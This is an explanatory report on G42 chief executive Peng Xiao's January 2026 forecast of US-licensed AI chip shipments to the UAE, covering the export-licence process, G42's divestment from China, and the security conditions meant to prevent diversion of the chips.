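# G42's January 2026 forecast of US AI chip deliveries to the UAE

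## What G42's chief executive said in January 2026

In January 2026 Peng Xiao, chief executive of the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, forecast that the first advanced AI chips the United States had licensed for G42 would ship to the United Arab Emirates within a couple of months. He was speaking to Bloomberg Television at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. G42 wanted the chips, mostly Nvidia's, for the UAE–US AI Campus, a data centre site in Abu Dhabi that President Trump and Emirati officials had unveiled in May 2025. Suppliers needed the US government's permission to send G42 such chips, and the government gave it only in November 2025. A delivery followed in May 2026, later than Xiao forecast if a couple of months means two.

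### The forecast and its wording

Xiao gave the interview to the presenter Joumanna Bercetche. Reddy (2026) reported it at length in *UAE a global leader in artificial intelligence, says G42 CEO*, published in the Abu Dhabi newspaper *Aletihad* on 22 January.

Xiao expected the first batch of chips to ship within the next couple of months. Most would be Nvidia's, though G42 also held licences for chips from AMD, an American rival of Nvidia, and from Cerebras, a Californian company that G42 had backed as a startup. He expected the campus's first 200 megawatts of capacity to come online in the same period. After that, G42 planned to add 200 to 500 megawatts every quarter until the site reached 5,000 megawatts.

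Xiao spoke only of "the coming years", and those quarterly figures allow a wide range of finishing dates. Once the first 200 megawatts were running, 4,800 would remain. G42 would need about ten quarters at 500 megawatts a quarter, finishing in the second half of 2028, but 24 quarters at 200 megawatts a quarter, which runs into 2032.

Reports of the chips' timing differ slightly in wording. Chambers's *AI diffusion and infrastructure high on the agenda at Davos* quotes Xiao directly as saying the first batch "will be shipped to the UAE in the next couple months". OGN's *UAE to get advanced AI chips*, a trade-press item, has "within months". Ben's Bites' *G42 CEO Peng Xiao says AI chip shipments from Nvidia, AMD* is an aggregator's entry for Bloomberg's own article. Its headline has the chips "set to arrive" within "the next few months", but the opening words of the article beneath it mention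 only that G42 expects the first shipments. Xiao's own phrase deserves the most weight. Taken strictly, a couple of months from 22 January ends on 22 March 2026. People use the phrase loosely, and few would have considered a shipment in early April late, but "a few months" allows more time than Xiao's wording does.

"Shipped to the UAE" means that the chips have left the supplier's factory or warehouse, and perhaps that they have cleared customs and arrived, but not that they are in use. Technicians must first install each rack, connect it to power, cooling and a network, and test the whole assembly.

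The claim about the first 200 megawatts is less clear, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim about chips. If the first racks left their supplier in March, engineers could hardly have had 200 megawatts of them running that same month. The two claims fit together better if "online" meant that the buildings and their electricity would be ready for equipment. The official plan was also less specific about timing than Xiao was. According to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), the project's partners expected the first 200-megawatt cluster to go live at some point in 2026, so an opening in November, for example, would meet that plan but miss Xiao's forecast.

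The phrase "first batch" is also ambiguous. According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, the US government approved chip exports to the UAE for American companies such as Oracle in October 2025, while G42's licences remained unresolved. An American company's chips could therefore have reached the country before any of G42's. Xiao's remark makes most sense as a forecast about G42's chips, since he made it while describing the approvals his company had won. Neither Reddy nor Chambers gives the batch's size, so even a small shipment would count as the first batch.

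### G42, its owners and Peng Xiao

G42 is a holding company, founded in 2018, with businesses in health care, energy, finance, space and government services. Its name comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which 42 is the answer to the ultimate question of life. Its chairman and controlling shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser (Gordon, 2023, *The UAE’s leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*). He is also deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the country's president.

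The other known owners are Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, and two American companies, Silver Lake and Microsoft. Mubadala took its stake in 2020 and transferred two technology companies to G42 as part of the deal, but did not disclose the size of the stake, according to Hit 96.7's *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala takes stake in local AI company G42*. Silver Lake, a private equity firm, holds a minority share, according to MEED's *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders*. Microsoft also holds a minority share, and its president, Brad Smith, sits on the board with Silver Lake's Egon Durban and Mubadala's Khaldoon Al Mubarak, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*.

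American officials were uneasy about G42 for years before licensing chips to it. Gordon cited a November 2023 *New York Times* report that the Biden administration was pressing G42 to cut its ties with Chinese companies, including Huawei, which had supplied G42's technology infrastructure. Talal Al Kaissi, a senior G42 executive, told the newspaper that the company was working with Microsoft to replace that equipment and that it complied fully with regulations.

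Two G42 subsidiaries are directly relevant to the forecast. Khazna, which builds and runs data centres, is building the campus, so its work determines whether there is a powered hall for the chips. G42 holds the majority of Khazna's shares; Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that invests in AI, became minority shareholders in March 2025 (Khazna, 2025). Core42, the group's cloud and AI infrastructure company, sells computing capacity to customers. G42 formed it in October 2023 by merging three of its businesses.

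The campus is to cover ten square miles, according to Booth's *TIME* profile *G42* (2025). Its best-known part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt computing cluster that G42 is building and that the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* reports that Stargate UAE accounts for about 20% of the planned campus. The 200 megawatts in Xiao's forecast are the cluster's first instalment, equal to a fifth of Stargate UAE and about 4% of the campus.

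Xiao has run G42 since it was founded, according to MEED's *AI will disrupt every sector says G42 head* (2024). Before that he was chief technology officer and chief information officer of MicroStrategy, an American software company, according to his biography in M42's *Peng Xiao*. In 2023 he told the Fortune Global Forum that he had come to the UAE almost nine years earlier in answer to "a call to action from this nation", and confirmed that he had given up his US citizenship to become an Emirati. MBZUAI's *Peng Xiao* also lists him as a member of the council that develops Abu Dhabi's policy on AI and advanced technology.

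Xiao knew the state of the licences and the building site better than any outside analyst could, but he also had reason to sound confident. On 21 January, he had appeared on a panel at the UAE's pavilion in Davos with David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who described the UAE and G42 as a critical partner for the United States, according to G42 (2026). In the Bloomberg interview, Xiao also argued against calls for a pause in AI investment. He said that other countries would carry on regardless, and that the United States and its allies could lose influence and sales wherever a rival's technology arrived before theirs. A chief executive making that argument in front of his suppliers, his customers and officials of the government that licenses his chips is unlikely to volunteer a cautious date.

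### AI chips, megawatts and export licences

An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple calculations at the same time. An AI model consists mostly of long lists of numbers, and running it means multiplying and adding those numbers billions of times. An ordinary computer processor works through a few streams of instructions quickly, while an AI chip spreads the arithmetic over thousands of small units that work side by side. Nvidia developed its AI chips from graphics cards for video games. G42's case involves Nvidia's GB300, which is sold in racks of 72 AI chips wired together to work as one machine. Cerebras makes a single chip out of an entire disc of silicon. G42, which is a Cerebras customer, also bought about 1% of the company for $40 million in 2021, according to The Circuit's *Cerebras raises $5.5B ahead of Nasdaq debut in landmark IPO*.

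Companies use these chips for training, which makes a model, and inference, which uses the finished model to answer people's requests. During training, the chips process enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjust the model's numbers until its output improves. A training run occupies many chips at once for weeks or months and then ends, while inference continues for as long as the model has users and grows with their number. Xiao told Bloomberg that only a handful of large companies would go on investing heavily in training, while demand for inference, or "serving tokens to end users", already far exceeded supply. Tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, and the industry counts its output in them.

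Abu Dhabi's location matters more for inference than for training, because users notice the delay when a request travels a long way. Xiao said G42 could serve nearly four billion people from there with little delay, in markets "from Singapore to Milan".

Builders describe data centres in megawatts because electricity is usually what limits them. A watt measures the rate at which a device uses energy, and a megawatt is a million watts. Each chip draws power while it works and turns nearly all of it into heat, and the cooling system uses more power to remove that heat. The power supply to a building therefore limits how many chips it can hold. Unlike a count of chips, a figure in megawatts stays meaningful when the owner replaces the chips with a newer generation. But it describes only what a site can support, so a hall with 200 megawatts of power may have no chips in it. Some owners count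 only the electricity that reaches the computers and others include the cooling, so figures for different sites are not always comparable.

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a specific recipient abroad. It does not oblige anyone to make the sale. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences for advanced AI chips. It controls these chips because those used to answer customers' questions can also be used for weapons research or surveillance, and because the US government wants to keep the best ones out of China. A licence usually limits the quantity and can set conditions on where the recipient keeps the chips, who may use them and what the recipient must report.

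### What had to happen for the forecast to come true

The licence was already in place when Xiao spoke. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the sale to G42 of chips with computing power equal to 35,000 GB300s, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). That number was a maximum, as *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) describes an approval to buy "up to" that many.

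Next, G42 had to meet what the Commerce Department called "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The sale depended on them, so G42 could hold a licence and still have to satisfy officials before any chips were shipped. To do so, G42 used a compliance system it said it had developed, the Regulated Technology Environment, which it described as approved under the department's guidelines. Outsiders would have found the timing of this step the hardest to predict, because it depended on officials' judgement and had no published timetable.

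Nvidia and the other suppliers then had to make the equipment and assign it to G42. A licence did not give G42 priority, and it was competing with the largest American technology companies for the newest systems. Shipment came next, and it was the only one of these steps that Xiao literally promised in the sentence about chips. It did not depend on the campus being finished, because racks can be stored in a warehouse, and finishing a hall would not mean that its racks had arrived.

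Khazna had to complete the buildings before the chips could run. Xiao said more than 7,000 construction workers and over 100 cranes were working on the site around the clock. After construction, engineers must still commission a building by testing its power, cooling and equipment before it serves users. The facility was only entering commissioning when Khazna announced that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

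The last requirement was electricity. At the same Davos meeting, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that power grids "will hold things back" in most countries, because governments largely decide how fast grids grow. Abu Dhabi was better placed than most. Xiao said that abundant power was one of the UAE's two great advantages in AI, along with its network connections, and that the country was devoting as much as 5 gigawatts to the campus. The first phase needed 4% of that, so a power shortage was probably the smallest risk to his two-month timeline.

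## How G42 obtained US export licences

G42 waited longer for its licences than the American companies working alongside it in the UAE. US officials let Microsoft bring advanced chips into the country in late 2024 and approved further American projects there in the autumn of 2025. They did not approve the sale of Nvidia's newest chips to G42 until 19 November 2025. The UAE was on a US list of countries to which every such shipment needed a licence, and officials were slow to grant one to G42 because of its history of Chinese suppliers and investments.

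### Which chips need a licence, and who decides

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips to control by measuring their performance. Its first rule of this kind, in October 2022, was aimed at China. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) simplified the thresholds, using a measure called total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800.

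A chip is in the top controlled class if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could get around the limit by wiring together a larger number of small, fast chips. A second class covers weaker data-centre chips. It starts at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2. The 2023 rule allowed suppliers to send this second class to the UAE under an exception, without an individual licence, so G42's difficulty was with the top class. Even Nvidia's H100, which is older than the GB300, is in the top class, with a TPP of about 15,800.

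Nvidia or another supplier normally applies for the licence and names G42 as the recipient. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then has nine days to approve the application, give notice that it intends to refuse it, return it or refer it to other departments, according to the bureau's *Part 750*. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can review any application. BIS controls advanced chips for reasons of "regional stability", which mainly concern Defense and State. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, with or without conditions, or refusal. If a department doesn't respond, BIS assumes it has no objection. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides. A department that still objects can appeal to two higher bodies and finally to the President.

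The rules set a 90-day limit for deciding a licence application or referring it to the President. The count can pause while BIS checks the recipient, the applicant negotiates conditions, or the State Department seeks assurances from the recipient's government. An application that depends on a foreign government's promises can therefore stay open much longer.

A licence covers only the goods, uses and parties described in the application. The exporter must tell the recipient about any conditions that apply to it, and BIS can revoke the licence without notice. In late 2024, G42 gave visiting American researchers, including two staff from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), documents listing some of the requirements it worked under. According to the Washington think tank's paper *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, these requirements included inspections, record-keeping,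 computer security monitoring and a duty to notify BIS of any breach.

### The UAE's position in the rules

The 2022 rule required licences for chips going to China and Macau. In 2023, BIS extended the requirement to all countries in its Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those that also belonged to the more trusted groups A:5 or A:6. The UAE was in D:4, the group for countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and was in neither trusted group. *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, uses the UAE as its example of a newly affected country. BIS extended the requirement because it worried that buyers in these countries would pass the chips on to China, and concerns about missiles had little to do with it.

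Emirati officials resented being placed in group D:4, which also included Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Yemen. One told the CSIS researchers that it was unfair to be "grouped with our crazy neighbors" when the UAE had worked with the United States on space and nuclear projects. Officials also complained that Washington had never explained what a country had to do to move to a better group. One said this uncertainty made the UAE hesitant to cut more of its ties with China.

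The 2023 rule was milder than the UAE's grouping suggests. BIS said it would generally presume approval for recipients in countries like the UAE, unless the recipient or its parent company was headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. G42, headquartered in Abu Dhabi, qualified for that presumption. But BIS also considers the reliability of each party to a sale and any intelligence about them, and G42's record counted against it in that assessment.

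In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced a broader system, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into three groups that commentators called tiers. Companies could send chips to a set of close allies without individual permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would continue to presume refusal for countries under an arms embargo. For the countries in between, BIS would presume approval until a country's total reached a fixed allocation, then refuse further applications, according to its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The UAE was in this middle group, according to EnterpriseAM's *The UAE's USD 1.4 tn US investment might ease access*.

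Each of these countries could receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million from 2025 to 2027, according to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* puts the cap at 50,000 chips and adds that a country could double it through an agreement with the US government. The two figures agree if the chips are H100s, since 790 million divided by 50,000 is 15,800, roughly the TPP of one H100.

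A company such as G42 could apply for separate authorisation, outside the cap, to build data centres in named places, up to a set size. American cloud companies could apply for a more generous single authorisation to build in most of the world, provided they kept at least half of their controlled chips in the United States and put no more than 7% in any one country outside the allied group. If the system had lasted, American companies would probably have owned much of the UAE's new computing capacity.

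Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule and told its enforcement officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites, among other reasons, the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had downgraded to "second-tier status".

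BIS never completed the repeal. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the rule "remains legally in effect" although nobody was enforcing it. BIS had sent a regulation on the subject for White House review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The cap was therefore still law, though unenforced, when Xiao made his forecast in Davos.

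The announcement removed the cap for the UAE in practice, but chip exports there still needed a licence. BIS explained in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) that it had kept enforcing the licence requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The UAE stayed in D:4 until that rule moved it in July 2026, so BIS still had to approve each sale of the most advanced chips to G42 throughout 2025.

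### G42's break with China

American officials were worried about more than the Huawei equipment in G42's data centres. G42 had also invested in Chinese technology companies. According to CSIS, prominent US national security officials openly criticised ties between companies in G42's portfolio and Chinese military and intelligence firms. They also criticised Xiao's personal affiliations with companies that they believed contributed to China's military development and to human rights abuses. G42 had also reportedly absorbed much of DarkMatter, an Emirati company that *Wired* linked to covert hacking and surveillance of journalists and activists.

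G42 responded by withdrawing from China. In December 2023 Xiao told the *Financial Times*, "We cannot work with both sides. We can't." A senior G42 representative told the CSIS researchers that in November 2023 the company had sold its stakes in three Chinese firms: ByteDance, which owns TikTok, the server maker xFusion and the phone maker Honor. In February 2024, G42's $10 billion investment arm, 42X Fund, said it had given up all its investments in China. According to Hawkins's Bloomberg report, *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, G42 also promised US lawmakers that it would stop buying Chinese equipment.

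The removal of the hardware is the better supported of these claims. G42 valued the Chinese equipment it scrapped at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although one of its representatives admitted that a sizeable part had already lost much of its value. Microsoft was not a neutral witness, since it was investing in G42 and wanted chip licences of its own, but its officials told the researchers that Microsoft staff had visited G42's sites and seen workers removing Huawei equipment.

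The divestment is more doubtful. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that G42's Chinese holdings had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company. Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, also oversees Lunate, so the transfer would have left the shares under his control. CSIS judged it closer to a reorganisation than a true divestment. The CSIS researchers also found it odd that China, which had retaliated against other countries for removing its equipment, had not publicly complained about G42. They thought this might point to a quiet understanding between the two governments, but had no direct evidence of one.

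Other Emirati companies did not follow G42. The state-owned telecoms group e&, which then owned 40% of Khazna, signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024 that covered data centres and other infrastructure. One senior Emirati strategist told the researchers that his government would never accept a complete break with China, the country's largest trading partner. Officials described a separation limited to AI and other sensitive technology.

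### Microsoft's $1.5 billion

G42's promise to drop Huawei cleared the way for Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024, according to Hawkins. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, this was a contract between Microsoft and G42, which they drew up in consultation with the US and UAE governments.

The deal reportedly barred G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and G42 had to ask Microsoft before sharing the technology with other governments or with armed forces. US Defense Department contractors tested the data centres that Microsoft operated with G42 for weaknesses that China could exploit. If G42 broke the terms, US officials could turn to Microsoft, an American company with an incentive to protect its own licences.

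Microsoft was the first to benefit from the arrangement. In late 2024 the US government reportedly approved the export of H100s to a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE. G42 and Khazna were building three data centres for Microsoft at the time, so G42 gained business from the approval but no chips of its own. One G42 executive told the CSIS researchers that the company was "just collateral damage" in the contest between the United States and China. He also said that the cost of compliance was driving customers to competitors with looser controls.

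### The agreement of May 2025

President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled the UAE–US AI Campus on 15 May 2025, the day companies would have had to start complying with the diffusion rule. The two governments had agreed on a framework called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. They reserved the campus's computing power for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", according to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon. A G42 company could fall into the second category if Washington approved it. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, the movement of controlled chips to people or countries not allowed to have them.

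The agreement let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with 20% going to G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. That is up to 100,000 a year for G42 and 400,000 for American companies operating in the UAE. An earlier proposal would have capped the whole country at 100,000. The agreement's figures were the most the US government was willing to license, and suppliers still needed a licence for each sale.

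In return, the UAE was to invest in the United States. It had already pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years, mostly in technology and energy, after Sheikh Tahnoon met Trump in March 2025. At that meeting, he reportedly sought easier access to chips. Tom's Hardware treats the pledge as part of the May agreement, but EnterpriseAM reported it while the diffusion rule still applied to the UAE, so the agreement probably built on an existing promise.

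The May agreement also tied chip deliveries to particular investments. Tom's Hardware describes the two sides as matching each other "dollar-for-dollar", and Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales* describes deliveries timed to coincide with Emirati spending on American technology infrastructure. Neither explains how officials would count investment, or whether a signed commitment would be enough to release chips before any money was transferred. According to G42, Xiao said more loosely in November 2025 that the company would "continue to match in the U.S." whatever it built in the UAE.

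### Licences for American companies first

Five months after the ceremony, Nvidia was still waiting for licences because the two governments had not settled the UAE's investment commitments. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, expressed frustration at the delay, according to Middle East AI News. BIS issued the first licences under the agreement in October 2025.

Middle East AI News reported that those licences were worth several billion dollars and Tom's Hardware reported tens of billions, though both cited Bloomberg. BIS had approved only a first set of permits. The 500,000 chips that Tom's Hardware described in its headline as on their way to the Gulf were the most the agreement allowed in a year.

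These licences went to American companies, not to G42. Microsoft was among them, and its president, Brad Smith, said the company had to meet "very strict conditions" to get approval.

No official publicly explained why G42 had to wait, but the reports suggest two likely reasons. The first is that the US has more control over American companies. US authorities can prosecute an American company that lets its chips be diverted, or deny it future licences, and it has far more to lose in the United States than G42 does. According to Tom's Hardware, Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had confirmed that only data centres under approved American operators could run the chips. A sale to G42 for its own use did not fit easily with that condition. The second likely reason is concern about China. Hawkins reported that the wider talks with the UAE dealt partly with risks related to China, and that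 some Trump administration officials were still worried about the Gulf states' ties to Beijing. Investment may have mattered too, since future rounds of licences were to depend on how the UAE's spending progressed.

### The approval of 19 November 2025

About five weeks later, on 19 November, the department announced that it had authorised exports to G42 and to Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government. Each could buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

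Saudi Arabia's crown prince was in Washington that week (Business Recorder, *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE*, 2025). The timing and the equal quantities suggest that diplomacy influenced the decision, since two companies with different building plans would be unlikely to need exactly the same number of chips. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), the UAE's ambassador welcomed the news and described Emirati investments in American data centres, energy and chip manufacturing.

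If the reported split of the May agreement was right, the 35,000 chips approved for G42 were about a third of what it could expect in a single year and 7% of the annual limit for the whole country. The approval covered the first phase. Talal Al Kaissi, who had handled much of G42's negotiation with the Commerce Department, said the campus was "going to require a lot more", according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025).

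The word "equivalent" sets the limit in computing power, so G42 could presumably fill part of it with other models, and perhaps with other makers' chips. Xiao said in Davos that his company also held licences for chips from AMD and Cerebras, but the Commerce Department's statement names only Nvidia's product. In its own statement the next day, G42 listed AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm among the companies with which it could now expand its work, but did not claim a separate licence for any of them. Xiao may have meant that suppliers could draw on the same allowance of 35,000, or that BIS had issued further licences without announcing them.

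Both are plausible. G42 was already Cerebras's largest customer in 2024, but it ran one of its Cerebras clusters in California, where the machines needed no export licence. It wanted to offer computing power without customers having to care whose chips supplied it, so it had good reason to seek licences for several makers' chips. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the extra licences exist, because US law generally requires BIS to keep information about individual licences confidential. If they do exist, G42 could import more computing power than the November announcement suggests.

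The approval also came before the details were settled. The department wrote that BIS "is engaging with the companies" about its security and reporting requirements, which implies that talks were continuing. People familiar with the agreements told Bloomberg that the deals included terms to prevent diversion, but would not describe the conditions on G42's chips. In January 2026 Soliman urged the department to publish its requirements and to define how long delivery should take after an approval. He pointed out that new generations of AI chips quickly overtake older ones, so every month of delay reduces what the buyer gets for its money.

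## The security conditions on the chips

The US government has not published the security conditions on G42's chips. When the Commerce Department approved the sale in November 2025, it said BIS would "monitor compliance on an ongoing basis", but did not list the requirements. Most of what outsiders know comes from G42, which has described its compliance system in interviews and press releases. A State Department official added some detail in testimony to Congress in February 2026, and the documents G42 showed CSIS researchers in 2024 give an idea of the earlier terms.

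The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* describes Emirati assurances that the chips would not fall into the wrong hands as vital to getting US permission. Outsiders do not know how often American officials can inspect G42's sites, which customers G42 must turn away, how quickly it must report a problem, or what the penalty for a breach is. BIS can revoke a licence, which would stop further shipments but would not bring back chips already installed in Abu Dhabi.

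The conditions have to deal with three risks. Chips could leave G42's control, people barred from using them could reach them over a network, and insiders or hackers could steal the AI models and data held on the same machines. Each risk needs its own safeguards, because counting the racks in a hall, for example, doesn't show who has been using them.

### Diversion of hardware

Diversion often begins with a lawful sale. A supplier ships chips to an approved buyer, and someone later moves them to China or another barred destination.

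The basic safeguard is physical control of the chips. G42 says it restricts access to its regulated chips and screens the staff who work with them. The requirements CSIS saw also included inspections and record-keeping, which would let an inspector compare the serial numbers on the racks with the supplier's shipping records. According to the Federal Register, BIS has an export control officer in the UAE and works with Emirati authorities to watch for diversion.

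An inspection shows where the chips were on the day of the visit, and its reliability depends on the inspector having an accurate list of what the supplier shipped. The risk also continues after G42 replaces its chips. The H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022, is still in the top controlled class, so G42 will have to account for its H100s long after it buys faster chips. Essaid (2024) reported, in *G42 is well placed to 'move forward' as US elections approach*, Xiao's assurance that the United States could see how G42 retired old systems "and where they go".

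On-chip location checks could cover the time between inspections. In the usual design, a trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shanghai, roughly 6,500 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, would take at least 65 milliseconds to reply over fibre to a server there.

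This method gives only a maximum distance, so it can't identify the building. A slow reply may mean only that the network is busy. A disconnected chip does not reply at all, which would be a useful warning, but it would come after the chip had gone. The result also depends on the key staying secret.

Some members of Congress want to make location checks compulsory. G42 says its planned monitoring system will "verify geolocation and physical control" of its chips, but its announcement does not explain how. The system might time signals in this way, or do something much simpler, such as keep a register of addresses.

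### Remote access by barred users

Cloud customers normally use AI chips over a network without possessing them, so G42 can't prevent remote access without closing its business. It has to prevent access by unauthorized users instead. A Chinese company that rented time on a rack in Abu Dhabi would get much of the benefit of owning it without any chip crossing a border, and inspectors who checked only that the racks were in place would not detect it.

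The main safeguards are customer screening and logging. An operator can check a customer's identity, owners and home country before it opens an account. Afterwards it can record which account used which machines, when and for how long. Xiao said in 2024 that US officials could see which end users G42's technology served and how they used it.

Screening can fail if a customer hides its real owner or lets somebody else use its account. G42 might see a properly registered company in a third country and know nothing about the client behind it. Logs have a similar weakness because they identify the account, not the person who benefits from the work. They can still show unusual activity that warrants investigation, such as a customer that signed up to run a chatbot but then occupied thousands of chips for a month.

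How much an operator can see of its customers' activity also depends on what it sells. When G42 runs a model and customers send questions to it, every request passes through G42's software. A customer that rents whole machines and runs its own programs on them reveals much less, perhaps only how much power and network traffic it uses. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster, so they would presumably do much of the screening there.

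CSIS urged American policymakers to ask what the UAE's government was doing to get Emirati technology companies other than G42 to separate from China in AI. If one of these companies became a customer, G42 could screen it and confirm its identity, yet have little idea what it later gave its Chinese partners.

### Theft of models and data

A trained AI model is a set of files. A thief who copies them can run the model on other chips, and the owner may not notice because the originals are still there. If OpenAI runs its best models at Stargate UAE, some of the most valuable American software will be in a data center that G42 built.

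G42 lists staff screening, strict authorisation, continuous monitoring and "segregation mechanisms" among its safeguards. It does not define segregation, but the term probably means keeping the regulated machines apart from the company's other systems. The company says its controls are aligned with US cybersecurity standards, including the "principles" of NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. US federal agencies choose measures from the catalogue and have assessors test them. G42's wording is weaker than a claim that it has adopted a particular set of these measures or passed such a test.

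Access rules are least useful against employees who need the files for their work, because the log entry looks the same whether an engineer opens a model to work on it or to sell it. The requirements that CSIS saw obliged G42 to tell BIS about any breach, but a company can report only the breaches it discovers. It may also hesitate to report those promptly when its supply of chips depends on its reputation for security.

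### The Regulated Technology Environment

G42 calls these safeguards the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE). In October 2024, Talal Al Kaissi of Core42 said his company had "invested heavily" for eight to twelve months to prepare for controlled chips (The National, *Nvidia H100 chip will help UAE tech sector*, 2024). The work therefore began between October 2023 and February 2024, soon after BIS extended its licence requirement to the UAE.

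G42 has described the origins of the RTE in different ways. In November 2025 it called the RTE a framework "pioneered by G42", but in February 2026 it announced that it had developed the RTE under the guidance of the US and Emirati governments. The Circuit's *Core42 walks tightrope between AI growth and global regulation* (2025) describes it as Core42's proprietary system. Most likely Core42 built it and American officials told the company what they wanted to see.

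It is less clear who approved the RTE. G42 says it was approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines, but the department's statement on the chip sale did not mention it. In 2024 Xiao also said that G42 complied with the department's Validated End User policy, under which approved companies can receive chips without a licence for each sale. G42 still needed a licence for Nvidia's newest chips a year later, so it evidently did not have that status for them. The State Department came closest to a public endorsement in spring 2026, when it acknowledged G42's progress in building an "already operational" RTE, but this was not a certification.

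Xiao said in 2024 that under the RTE, American officials could see which products, staff and software entered the country and how G42 used each of them, "from cradle to grave".

The system also has a commercial purpose. According to The Circuit, Core42 developed it to keep data within a country, and its general counsel, Roopal Jobanputra, called it a "sovereign wrapper" that lets government clients use public cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure. The two purposes could conflict, because American officials want to know who is using the chips and for what, while a government may choose a sovereign cloud to keep foreign officials from finding out. G42 does not explain in its public descriptions which purpose would take priority.

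The RTE had some history before the November 2025 approval. Core42 announced in October 2024 that it would use Nvidia H100s in the UAE, and Semafor reported that G42's security measures had helped the company win licences for Nvidia chips under the Biden administration. A G42 spokesperson told Semafor that these measures provided "verifiable assurance against diversion or misuse".

Outsiders cannot verify that G42 meets the security conditions. BTW Media's *G42 and the Proof Burden of Sovereign AI Workloads* found no public, independent, standardised results for G42's access controls. BIS monitors compliance but has published no findings on G42. G42's descriptions of the RTE do not name an auditor. Microsoft gained audit rights over G42's use of its technology through their 2024 assurance agreement, according to The Next Web, but it is not an independent auditor because it owns part of G42.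 Xiao's statement that "there is no back door" may well be true, but the evidence for it is not public.

### The common operating picture

On 23 February 2026, G42 announced that it intended to add a monitoring system called a common operating picture. In the military, the term means a shared display that gives every headquarters the same current information. G42's version would continuously show where its American chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorised, so officials would not have to wait for an inspection or a report.

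Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and the environment, praised the plan the next day at the House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing *Advancing National Security Through Commercial Diplomacy* (2026). He said it could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" that nobody was misusing G42's clusters (Combs, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, 2026). Helberg called it a voluntary pilot. He said that if it succeeded, it could spread to the other members of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for AI and critical minerals (MEXC, *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips*, 2026).

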